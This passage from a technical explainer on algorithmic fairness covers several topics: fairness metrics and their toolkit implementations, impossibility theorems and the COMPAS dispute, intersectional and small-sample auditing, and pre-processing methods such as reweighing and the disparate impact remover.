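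The signed mean in AIF360 needs the most care, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If group B's TPR were 0.10 lower than group A's and its FPR 0.10 higher, the model would be worse for group B, but the average odds difference would be zero. AIF360's documentation says that zero indicates equality of odds, which is false in this case. In a GitHub discussion about adding a similar metric, Fairlearn's maintainers noticed the cancelling and decided to ignore the signs. One maintainer was very surprised by it, since the point of looking at the two rates separately is to stop one from making up for the other.

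A third library, Jurity, from the investment company Fidelity, uses nearly the same name for another formula. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, which documents the library, defines "average odds" with the TPR gap reversed. With group B as the first group, the scholarship model gets (−0.05 + 0.10)/2 = 0.025. Under this definition, the gaps cancel when a model is stricter with one group by the same amount for completers and non-completers, a pattern that AIF360's version would detect.

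Selection rates cause fewer problems, but toolkits still compute the impact ratio differently. AIF360 always divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so the result exceeds 1 if the model favours the unprivileged group. Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest, so its result never exceeds 1 and does not show which group has the lower rate. Swapping the scholarship model's selection rates would give 1.59 in AIF360 and 0.63 in Fairlearn. Bellamy and colleagues also use "disparate impact" for the ratio of base rates in a dataset. That ratio does not depend on a model, and it is 0.60 for the scholarship data.

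A developer can avoid most of this confusion by reading each group's rates before any summary of them. Delaney and colleagues recommend that data scientists focus on each group's figures, which show direct harms such as a low selection rate. One of Fairlearn's maintainers gave similar advice in the GitHub discussion, saying that separate rates make trade-offs much more explicit.

### Why the criteria conflict

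A fund that cannot choose among these criteria might hope to satisfy all of them, but when base rates differ this is almost always impossible. The reason lies in the definitions. Let p be a group's base rate and n its size. The group has p × n completers, so the model produces TPR × p × n true positives. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing the false positives by the number of non-completers, (1 − p) × n, gives

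FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × TPR

Suppose the fund wants a TPR of 0.80 and a precision of 0.80 in both groups. In group A, where p is 0.50, the FPR must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. In group B, where p is 0.30, it must be 0.429 × 0.25 × 0.80, or about 0.086. No adjustment to the model can change these FPRs while meeting both targets. Group B has 120 completers, so a TPR of 0.80 means 96 true positives. A precision of 0.80 then means 24 false positives among the 280 non-completers, which is an FPR of 8.6%.

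The table below shows what happens when the fund keeps group B's TPR at 0.80, equal to group A's, and also equalises one other rate.

| Rate that matches group A | Selected in group B | Selection rate | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 120 | 0.30 | 0.086 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 152 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Selection rate | 200 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Chouldechova used this formula to prove that if two groups have different base rates, a tool with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (1 − TPR). The one exception is a model that never selects a non-completer. Its precision is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, and its TPRs can also be equal, even if it misses many completers.

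Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for positive cases, and likewise for negative cases. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

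The core of the argument is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with positive labels and y the average score of people with negative labels, each the same in both groups. Then p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to

(p / (1 − p)) × (1 − x) = y

Two groups with different base rates have different values of p/(1 − p). The same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if x = 1 and y = 0. Every positive case then scores 1 and every negative case scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

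The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, including human judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a method can nearly meet the three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The size of the conflict therefore depends on the data. If group B's base rate were 0.48 instead of 0.30, a TPR and precision of 0.80 would require an FPR of 0.185, close enough to group A's 0.20 that few people would object.

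### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known because of COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whether to release people before trial.

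For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters matched COMPAS scores to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Here, a positive prediction hurts the person who receives it. The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
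|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica criticized the tool for its unequal error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered that a higher-risk score was right about 60% of the time for both groups. It argued that unequal error rates naturally result from unbiased scoring when the groups' scores are distributed differently, and that these rates are of no practical use to criminal justice agencies. ProPublica replied that the tool looks very different to a defendant it has wrongly classified as a future criminal.

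These rates are easy to confuse, and ProPublica mixed up two of them in its reply. It wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants "were misclassified", but 45% is the share of Black non-reoffenders who got a higher-risk score. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend. On that measure COMPAS was slightly harder on white defendants, which helps Northpointe's case.

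The formula shows how both sides could be right. If COMPAS had had a TPR and a precision of 60% in both groups, the base rates alone would have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap roughly three-quarters as large as the one ProPublica found. Northpointe could have eliminated the gap by matching the white false positive rate while keeping precision equal, but Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would then have missed around 70% of Black defendants who reoffended.

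Chouldechova also tested whether criminal history explained the difference. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants' odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times those of white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. Criminal history therefore does not fully explain the difference, but the adjustment covers too few characteristics to show that the score penalised race itself.

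To estimate the harm, she considered a policy that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high-risk score. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the gap in FPR multiplied by the difference between the high-risk and low-risk penalties. If a high-risk score added 12 months, Black non-reoffenders in Broward County would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white non-reoffenders. Courts do not sentence by score alone, so this illustrates how the gap could matter and does not estimate what COMPAS did.

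Data errors can affect some group metrics more than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many reoffenders. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. This changes precision substantially but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding is based on those two rates, so it still holds.

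The label records arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders from one group more often, both the error rates and the precision could be misleading.

By the end of 2016, four groups of researchers had separately concluded that no score could satisfy both sides. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova then reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Precision stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, because classifying them as high risk now required stronger evidence. Broward County did not change how it used the scores.

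### How people argue for one metric over another

The theorems rule out satisfying every metric at once, but they do not establish which to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. Corbett-Davies, Pierson, Feller and Goel, in The Washington Post (2016), described the COMPAS dispute as an ethical question about what fairness means.

People disagree partly because they judge the system from different positions. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the point of view of someone passing sentence and biased from a defendant's. A judge wants to know what a score implies, so precision and calibration matter most. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if a score means different things for different groups, the judge has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. A defendant who will not reoffend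 wants to know the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway. If that chance is greater in one group, its members who will not reoffend bear an undeserved burden.

Nathan Srebro, one of the computer scientists who proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity, made the defendant's argument. Prediction is always uncertain, so its mistakes will harm someone. He told ProPublica that unless error rates are equal, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Chouldechova likewise suggested that giving up equal precision may sometimes be the best choice, since keeping it while equalising one error rate can make the other much worse. But equal error rates usually require a different cut-off for each group, so two defendants with the same estimated risk could be classified differently because of their race. Many people consider this the clearest kind of unfairness.

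In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel reject parity as the goal and argue that decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. The relative harm of the two kinds of error then determines the threshold. If the scholarship fund thinks missing a completer is twice as bad as funding someone who drops out, selecting an applicant whose probability of completing is p makes sense when 2p > 1 − p, so the threshold is one-third. In general, if missing a positive case is r times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + r). This calculation doesn't depend on the applicant's group. If the thresholds differed by group, the fund would sometimes reject one applicant and select a less promising one from the other group.

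A single threshold usually produces unequal selection rates, error rates and precision across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider these gaps poor evidence of discrimination because each rate averages over many people far from the threshold, as in the recruitment example above. They also warn that enforcing parity can harm the groups it is meant to protect. For instance, a fund that lowered its threshold for group B might leave more of that group's members with student debt and no degree.

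One reply is that the argument depends on good estimates of risk. The health-care algorithm applied one threshold to everybody and still gave too little help to Black patients, because its scores measured cost. A single threshold also doesn't help a group whose risk the model predicts poorly. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept much of this, and say that calibration alone gives little assurance that decisions are equitable. Part of the remaining disagreement is empirical, about how often real scores are good enough for a single threshold to be fair. In criminal justice, where the label is an arrest, there is good reason to doubt that they are.

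The costs are also open to dispute. Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false positive. By the formula above, a ratio of 2.6 gives a threshold of 28% and a ratio of 15 gives 6%. In ProPublica's data, even among defendants with low scores, 29% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants reoffended. Those figures are somewhat inflated, but taken at face value they would put the average low-risk defendant above either threshold. A court that set its threshold by the costs would then treat most defendants as dangerous, unless it decided that jailing a harmless person is much worse than the estimates assume. People who disagree about error rates are likely to disagree about that too.

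## Metrics for individuals, combined groups and small samples

Group metrics are averages, so they can hide unfair treatment of individuals and of smaller groups within the ones the user compares. For example, a scholarship fund could select applicants from groups A and B at equal rates and still accept one applicant while rejecting another with almost the same record.

### Treating similar people similarly

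Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision get similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a formula. Let d(x, y) be a number from 0 to 1 that states how different two applicants are, and let M(x) be the model's probabilities of selecting or rejecting applicant x. The condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

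For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two applicants' chances of selection. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has a 0.60 chance, the other's chance must lie between 0.55 and 0.65. A fixed cut-off breaks this rule whenever two applicants less than 1 apart fall on opposite sides of it, because their chances are then 1 and 0, a difference of 1. Satisfying the rule therefore requires something like a lottery among borderline applicants.

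A model that selects everyone satisfies the condition. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* that a model that reverses every decision of a fair one does too. But Dwork and colleagues combine the condition with a second requirement, that the decision-maker minimise its own losses among the models that satisfy it, which normally rules out useless ones.

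Obtaining the similarity measure d is harder, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to it one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want the measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They also allow for adjusted measures, and give the example of admissions offices that add points to disadvantaged students' test scores. So people who disagree about whether grades understate some students' ability will also disagree about which students are similar.

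Toolkits get around the problem by computing similarity from the data. The consistency score in AI Fairness 360, which Bellamy and colleagues took from earlier work by Zemel and colleagues, compares each person's outcome with the average outcome of the k people whose features are closest:

consistency = 1 − average of |own outcome − mean outcome of the k nearest neighbours|

A score of 1 means that everyone got the same outcome as their neighbours. Suppose a fund makes these four decisions, and k is 1.

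| Applicant | Exam score (out of 100) | Advanced courses (out of 10) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 8 | Selected |
| Q | 80 | 1 | Rejected |
| R | 60 | 8 | Selected |
| S | 60 | 1 | Rejected |

If similarity means having similar exam scores, consistency is 0, because everyone's nearest neighbour got the opposite decision. It rises to 1 when similarity means having taken a similar number of advanced courses, because everyone's nearest neighbour then got the same decision. When both features are used, the result depends on how they are scaled. In raw units, P is 7 away from Q and 20 from R, so consistency is 0. After dividing each column by its maximum, P is 0.7 from Q and 0.2 from R, and consistency is 1. If Q and S attended a school that offers only one advanced course, the perfect score hides the unfairness that a critic would want to find.

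### Entropy indices

Speicher and colleagues proposed a measure that covers individuals and groups at once, borrowed from the study of income inequality. Each person receives a "benefit" b, equal to the prediction minus the label plus 1. A false positive therefore has a benefit of 2, a correct decision 1 and a false negative 0. The generalized entropy index measures how unequally the n people share these benefits, where μ is the mean benefit and α is a constant that the user chooses:

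GE(α) = 1/(n × α × (α − 1)) × Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1]

The Theil index is the version for α = 1, where the formula becomes (1/n) × Σ (b/μ) × ln(b/μ). Both indices are 0 when everyone has the same benefit.

In the scholarship example, 102 applicants have a benefit of 2, 802 have 1 and 96 have 0, so μ is 1.006. GE(2) is 0.098 and the Theil index is 0.135. Both figures are hard to interpret because they mix unfairness with inaccuracy. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, GE(2) is half the error rate. Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with two classifiers and ten people. One classifier makes four errors and scores 0.2, while the other makes six and scores 0.3. The first counts as fairer because its score is lower, even though it is right about everyone in one group and only a quarter of the people in another.

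The index splits into inequality between groups and inequality within them. For the scholarship model, the between-group part of GE(2) is about 0.00003, or 0.03% of the total. A group's mean benefit is its selection rate minus its base rate plus 1, which gives 1.000 for group A and 1.015 for group B. The index therefore reflects group B's slight surplus of scholarships over completers but almost none of the TPR gap.

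Speicher and colleagues use the split to show that a mitigation method that reduces only between-group inequality can increase within-group inequality by more, so that total inequality rises. They found cases of this in real data. None of the practical projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* used an entropy index.

### When each attribute looks fair but a combination does not

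Suppose another fund selects 500 of 1,000 applicants.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 170/360 = 47% | 230/440 = 52% | 400/800 = 50% |
| Black | 90/160 = 56% | 10/40 = 25% | 100/200 = 50% |
| All | 260/520 = 50% | 240/480 = 50% | 500/1,000 = 50% |

A model can select men and women at equal rates, and Black and white applicants at equal rates, yet select Black women at most half as often as everyone else. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour a party, though it can arise without any intent. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), models that were fair on each attribute separately were still substantially unfair to subgroups.

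Checking every combination is easy with two attributes and hard with many, since 20 yes-or-no attributes produce over a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues set a limit γ that every subgroup g must meet:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

The measure multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. The same formula works for false positive rates, using only people with negative labels. To find the worst subgroup without listing them all, an auditor trains a second model to predict the decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. If it succeeds, the people it picks out form a group that the original model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods worked in their test on crime data with 18 sensitive attributes. Their training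 method, GerryFair, alternates between searching for such a group and correcting the model. AI Fairness 360 includes a version of it.

Weighting by group size can make a large gap in a small group look minor. For the Black women in the table, the formula gives 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.010. It gives 0.010 for the other three combinations too, because each is ten selections away from the overall rate, so an audit with a limit of 0.02 would pass the model. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this plays down the treatment of small minorities, who are often the people most exposed to discrimination. Kearns and colleagues chose the weighting because nobody can estimate rates reliably in very small groups.

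Foulds and colleagues' alternative, differential fairness, ignores group size. For every outcome y and every pair of combinations s and t, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(Ŷ = y | s) / P(Ŷ = y | t) ≤ e^ε

A smaller ε means more equal treatment, and the four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of about 0.22 for the favourable outcome. In the table the most extreme ratio is 56.25% to 25%, or 2.25, so ε is ln 2.25 = 0.81. For race or sex alone, ε is 0. Foulds and colleagues proved that a limit on ε for combinations of attributes also applies to each attribute alone. *Differential Fairness* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2023) is a later, fuller account of the method. A simpler related measure, the min-max ratio in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021), divides the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.44 here.

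Like demographic parity, differential fairness does not use the label. Foulds and colleagues defend this by arguing that measured differences in merit often result from disadvantage. Someone who accepts the labels would instead audit error rates in each combination of groups.

Researchers are still working on how to search subgroups for bias. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) proposes measuring bias by the largest gap across all subgroups, and proves that the sample size this requires grows linearly, whereas existing methods need exponentially more data. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) implements this measure in a Python toolkit that returns a readable description of the worst-treated subgroup.

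### How small groups mislead

All of these gaps come from samples. The scholarship model's TPR gap of 0.10 rests on 300 completers in group A and 120 in group B. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/300 + 0.70 × 0.30/120) = √(0.00053 + 0.00175) = 0.048

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, from 0.006 to 0.194. The data are therefore compatible with almost no gap and with one nearly twice as large as that measured. If the model had selected one more completer from group B, the interval would have included zero. A fund that tolerated gaps of up to 0.08 could not tell from these data whether its model complied. Testing more applicants from group A would barely narrow the interval, since group B accounts for about three-quarters of the variance.

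Noise also pushes the largest gap among many groups upwards. Suppose ten groups all have a true TPR of 0.75, and the test data contain 50 completers from each. Some groups will be lucky and others unlucky, and the difference between the highest and lowest measured rates will average about 0.19. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of group differences share this upward bias. For the variance between groups, they derived its exact size:

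expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the group rates

In the ten-group example, the measured variance would average 0.75 × 0.25/50 = 0.00375, all of it from sampling noise. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes this statistical bias. A developer who skips this step may adjust a model that needs no correction and make it less accurate for everyone.

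The bootstrap is the usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a complicated statistic. It resamples people from the dataset many times and recalculates the statistic each time. Lum and colleagues found that it often fails for measures of differences between groups, because resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data. Their "double-corrected" estimator corrects for both. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, uncorrected measures indicated significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. Some combinations of race and gender in that dataset contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one.

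Testing many groups creates false alarms too. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no true gap exists, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The scholarship gap has a p-value of about 0.04, so it would stop being significant if the fund also tested one other gap. The problem is worse when the auditor can search over any possible group because, as Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. They therefore restrict the search to groups that simple rules on sensitive attributes can define. An auditor can also search for a suspect group in one half of the data and test it in the other.

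Strict tests can miss real gaps, especially in small groups. With 20 completers in a group, even an ordinary 5% test would miss a true TPR gap of 0.20 from group A more than half the time. Leaving the group out is not a solution either, since Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise its members.

Support for all this varies between toolkits. In 2022, Lum and colleagues found that Fairlearn did not quantify uncertainty. Fairlearn's MetricFrame can now produce bootstrap intervals, although an interval for the largest gap still has the bias just described. Fairness Indicators reports confidence intervals, and Aequitas has an optional significance test. AI Fairness 360's standard metric functions return a single number, so users must calculate intervals themselves.

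### FairLogue and FairSelect

Studies of two toolkits from the University of Arizona show these problems in medical records. Both studies used data from *All of Us*, an American research programme that deliberately recruits people whom earlier studies left out.

In *FairLogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) predicted which patients would need surgery within six months of a glaucoma diagnosis. Their data covered 3,880 people, of whom 726 had the surgery. A logistic regression with 56 inputs reached an accuracy of 0.651 on held-out patients.

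| Group (patients tested) | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Black women (170) | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Black men (130) | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| White women (238) | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| White men (247) | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The TPR gap was 0.08 by race, 0.17 by gender and 0.33 across combinations of race and gender. The model missed more than half of the white men who went on to have surgery, which you can't see by comparing patients by race or gender alone.

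Some of the increase was inevitable because the rate for all men is a weighted average of the rates for the groups within it, so splitting groups can only widen the largest gap or leave it unchanged. Noise widens the gap further. If about 18.7% of each group had surgery, as in the full data, each TPR is calculated from only 24 to 46 patients, and chance alone would produce a largest gap of roughly 0.17. Under the same assumption, the gap between white women and white men has a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.52, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

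FairLogue checks whether error gaps between groups could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels, 200 times in this study, and comparing the resulting gaps with the observed ones. The "u-values" from this check were close to zero, which normally means that the disparities are consistent with chance. But Souligne and Subbian caution that u-values also approach zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome, whatever the model does, so the result doesn't show that the model is fair. The toolkit can also drop small groups, and the study left out those with fewer than 20 people.

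*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tests whether mitigation helps combined groups. Its 12 methods cover the three stages of intervention, can be used alone or together, and work with seven types of model. On artificial datasets, each with a known kind of bias, single methods reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.0175 on average and combinations of methods by 0.0331.

The results on real patients were much worse. The team predicted strokes within two years among 11,160 people with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. They developed the models on 8,777 patients and tested them on 2,383 from other states and later years. This test was demanding because the test group had a larger share of Black patients (28%, compared with 9% in the development group) and a higher stroke rate (15%, compared with 7%).

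| | Single methods | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.015 | −0.026 |

Most attempts to make the models fairer therefore failed by this measure, and on average they made the gap larger. The best combination reduced a random forest's gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no loss of accuracy. The best of many runs will look better than it is if a team uses the same patients to choose it and to score it. Souligne and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Their unmitigated decision tree had a gap of 1.000, the largest possible, which suggests that at least one combined group contained very few relevant cases. The study is good evidence that a team must test mitigation on its own data, but weaker evidence about which method to choose.

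## Changing the training data

Once a team is confident that a gap is more than noise, the earliest place it can act is the training data. Pre-processing methods change this data but not the learning algorithm, so most of them work with any kind of model. Some change the weight or label of training examples. Others change the features, so the organisation must change every new applicant's record in the same way before the model can score it.

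### Reweighing

Reweighing gives each training example a weight and changes nothing else. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from what the data would look like if group and label were unrelated. The share of examples with group a and label y would then be P(a) × P(y). The actual share is P(a, y), and the weight is the ratio of the two:

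w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Suppose the scholarship fund's training data have the same make-up as its 1,000 test applicants. Group B makes up 40% of applicants, and 42% of all applicants completed a degree. If group and completion were unrelated, completers from group B would make up 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of the data. But they make up only 12%, so each gets a weight of 0.168/0.12 = 1.40.

| Examples | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
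|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, completed | 300 | 0.84 | 252 |
| Group A, did not complete | 300 | 1.16 | 348 |
| Group B, completed | 120 | 1.40 | 168 |
| Group B, did not complete | 280 | 0.83 | 232 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 0.42 (252/600 and 168/400). During training, misclassifying a completer from group B adds 1.67 times as much to the model's total error as misclassifying one from group A.

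Weighting guarantees that the training data are balanced, but not that the trained model will discriminate less. Kamiran and Calders say only that this is likely. Suppose the model's only input is whether an applicant has a high exam score, and the high scorers are the same people the original model selected. After weighting, completers make up 75% of the high scorers and 17% of the low scorers. Selecting the high scorers is still the most accurate rule, so the selection rates stay at 0.50 and 0.315.

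Reweighing has a larger effect when the model can identify the group, either directly or through a proxy such as an address. In the unweighted data, 50% of group A and 30% of group B completed a degree, so group membership alone helps predict completion. Weighting removes that predictive value. If the model uses both exam score and group, its estimated probability of completion rises from 0.67 to 0.77 for high scorers in group B and falls from 0.80 to 0.74 for high scorers in group A. This favours group B, but the estimates no longer match the high scorers' actual completion rates.

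### Resampling, relabelling and synthetic records

If a learning algorithm cannot use weights, a developer can instead resample the data until the four sets of examples match the weighted counts in the table, such as by duplicating 48 completers from group B and dropping 48 from group A. The two techniques are so similar that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* classifies reweighing as a form of resampling.

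Uniform sampling picks the examples to duplicate or drop at random. Preferential sampling picks borderline cases, on the theory that past discrimination affected them most. It would duplicate the group B completers with the weakest records and drop the group A completers with the weakest records. Kamiran and Calders tried this on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. With a decision tree that could use sex as an input, the gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 16.5 percentage points to 3.3, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. They tested on unaltered records.

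Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging", changes the outcomes recorded in the training data. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in base rates multiplied by the two group sizes and divided by the total number of people, here 0.20 × 600 × 400/1,000 = 48. The fund would mark 48 completers from group A as non-completers and 48 non-completers from group B as completers, again starting with borderline cases. A model that reproduced the new labels perfectly would get 96 of the 1,000 real outcomes wrong. Kamiran and Calders proved that this is the smallest possible loss of accuracy when a perfect model is changed to close the gap while still selecting the same number of people.

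Developers can also generate synthetic records instead of duplicating or relabeling real ones. SMOTE, a widely used method from 2002, creates examples of a rare label by interpolating between similar real ones. Using it only to balance labels would not help the scholarship fund. If the fund added synthetic completers to each group in proportion to its real ones, until completers equaled non-completers overall, the base rates would be 0.58 for group A and 0.37 for group B, a slightly wider gap than before. If it instead added records only to group B, it would need 160 synthetic completers to match group A's original base rate of 0.50, more than the 120 real completers in group B. All 160 would derive from those 120, so they would repeat any peculiarities in how the fund had recruited or recorded them.

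### Making features look alike across groups

The disparate impact remover changes numerical features so that they no longer reveal a person's group. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. The remover finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values, which is the midpoint when there are two groups.

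Their illustration uses invented scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive the midpoint, 625. After repair, the scores have the same distribution in both groups. A repair level λ, from 0 to 1, controls how far each value moves:

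repaired value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × common value

At λ = 0.5 the woman would have 687.5 and the man 562.5. The order within each group does not change, so a model can still rank stronger applicants above weaker ones from the same group. The labels do not change either, so the gap in base rates stays the same. Bellamy and colleagues therefore left this method out of their comparison of datasets before and after pre-processing.

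How much full repair reduced accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative cases. It fell from about 74% to 72% on census income data, but from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing, on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people.

The remover also repairs one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal group membership. For example, if maths and writing marks rise together in one group but are unrelated in the other, the pair can help identify the group even when each mark has the same distribution in both. The remover works only on features whose values can be ranked, which excludes features such as field of study.

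Feldman and colleagues propose a way to check whether data need repair. The developer trains a model to predict the group from the other features, then averages its error rates for the two groups. If even the best possible model has an average error above 1/2 − β/8, where β is the disadvantaged group's selection rate, no decision based on those features can break the four-fifths rule. For group B's selection rate of 0.315, the limit is 0.461. Guessing "A" for everyone the scholarship model selects and "B" for everyone it rejects gives an average error of 0.408, so the fund's data fail the test. Showing that data pass is harder, because a developer can rarely be sure a model is the best possible predictor.

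Fairlearn's *Preprocessing* describes a simpler method, the correlation remover. It uses linear regression to estimate how each feature varies with the sensitive attribute, subtracts that variation, and drops the sensitive attribute from the data. A setting called alpha controls how much of the correlation is removed. With equal numbers of men and women in the SAT example, full removal would subtract 75 points from each woman's score and add 75 to each man's, so both groups would average 475.

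But the women's scores would still be twice as spread out as the men's. A cut-off of 575 would select about 16% of women and 2% of men, even though score and sex were no longer correlated. Fairlearn's developers warn that non-linear relationships may remain, and they expect the method to work best with linear models. Even a linear model can produce very unequal selection rates, though, as in this example.

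### Replacing or editing whole records

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace each person's features altogether. Their method creates a set of prototypes, which are artificial profiles, and describes each person by the probability of belonging to each one. An applicant's record might become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The method positions the prototypes to minimise

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

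Here L_z is the difference between the groups' average memberships, summed over the prototypes. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reproduce the original features, and L_y measures errors in predicting the label. The developer chooses the three weights, A_z, A_x and A_y.

Zemel and colleagues imagine an impartial body producing such representations and vendors building their own models on them. To test this, they predicted age from a representation they had trained to predict income. Compared with a model trained on the original features, accuracy dropped by less than 7% and the gap between men and women shrank by more than 97%.

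However, equal average memberships do not ensure equal decisions. Suppose there are two prototypes, with predicted completion rates of 0.8 and 0.2. In group A, 40% of people belong entirely to the first prototype and the rest entirely to the second. In group B, everyone belongs 40% to the first and 60% to the second. Both groups have the same average memberships and an average score of 0.44. But a cut-off of 0.5 selects 40% of group A and nobody from group B, and anyone who sees the memberships can tell the groups apart. Zemel and colleagues found that a simple predictor had difficulty recovering the group from their representations, but they acknowledge that this result is specific to that predictor. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, build representations through adversarial training instead.

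Optimized pre-processing keeps the original features but randomly edits people's records within limits. In *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) calculate the probability of changing each type of record into each other type. They keep the overall distribution of features and labels as close as possible to the original while meeting two constraints. Base rates may differ between groups by at most a chosen percentage, and the expected change to any individual's record must stay below a limit. Without the second constraint, the method could give everyone the record of a randomly chosen person.

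Calmon and colleagues applied this to about 5,000 of ProPublica's COMPAS records, allowing base rates to differ by about 10%.

| Group | Reoffending rate before | Reoffending rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

Among young Black men who had reoffended, the most common edit was to record that they had not. The next most common edit moved them from the under-25 age band to the 25–45 band. The recorded reoffending rates fell instead of converging on a value between them because the researchers had set a very high penalty for recording that someone had reoffended when they had not.

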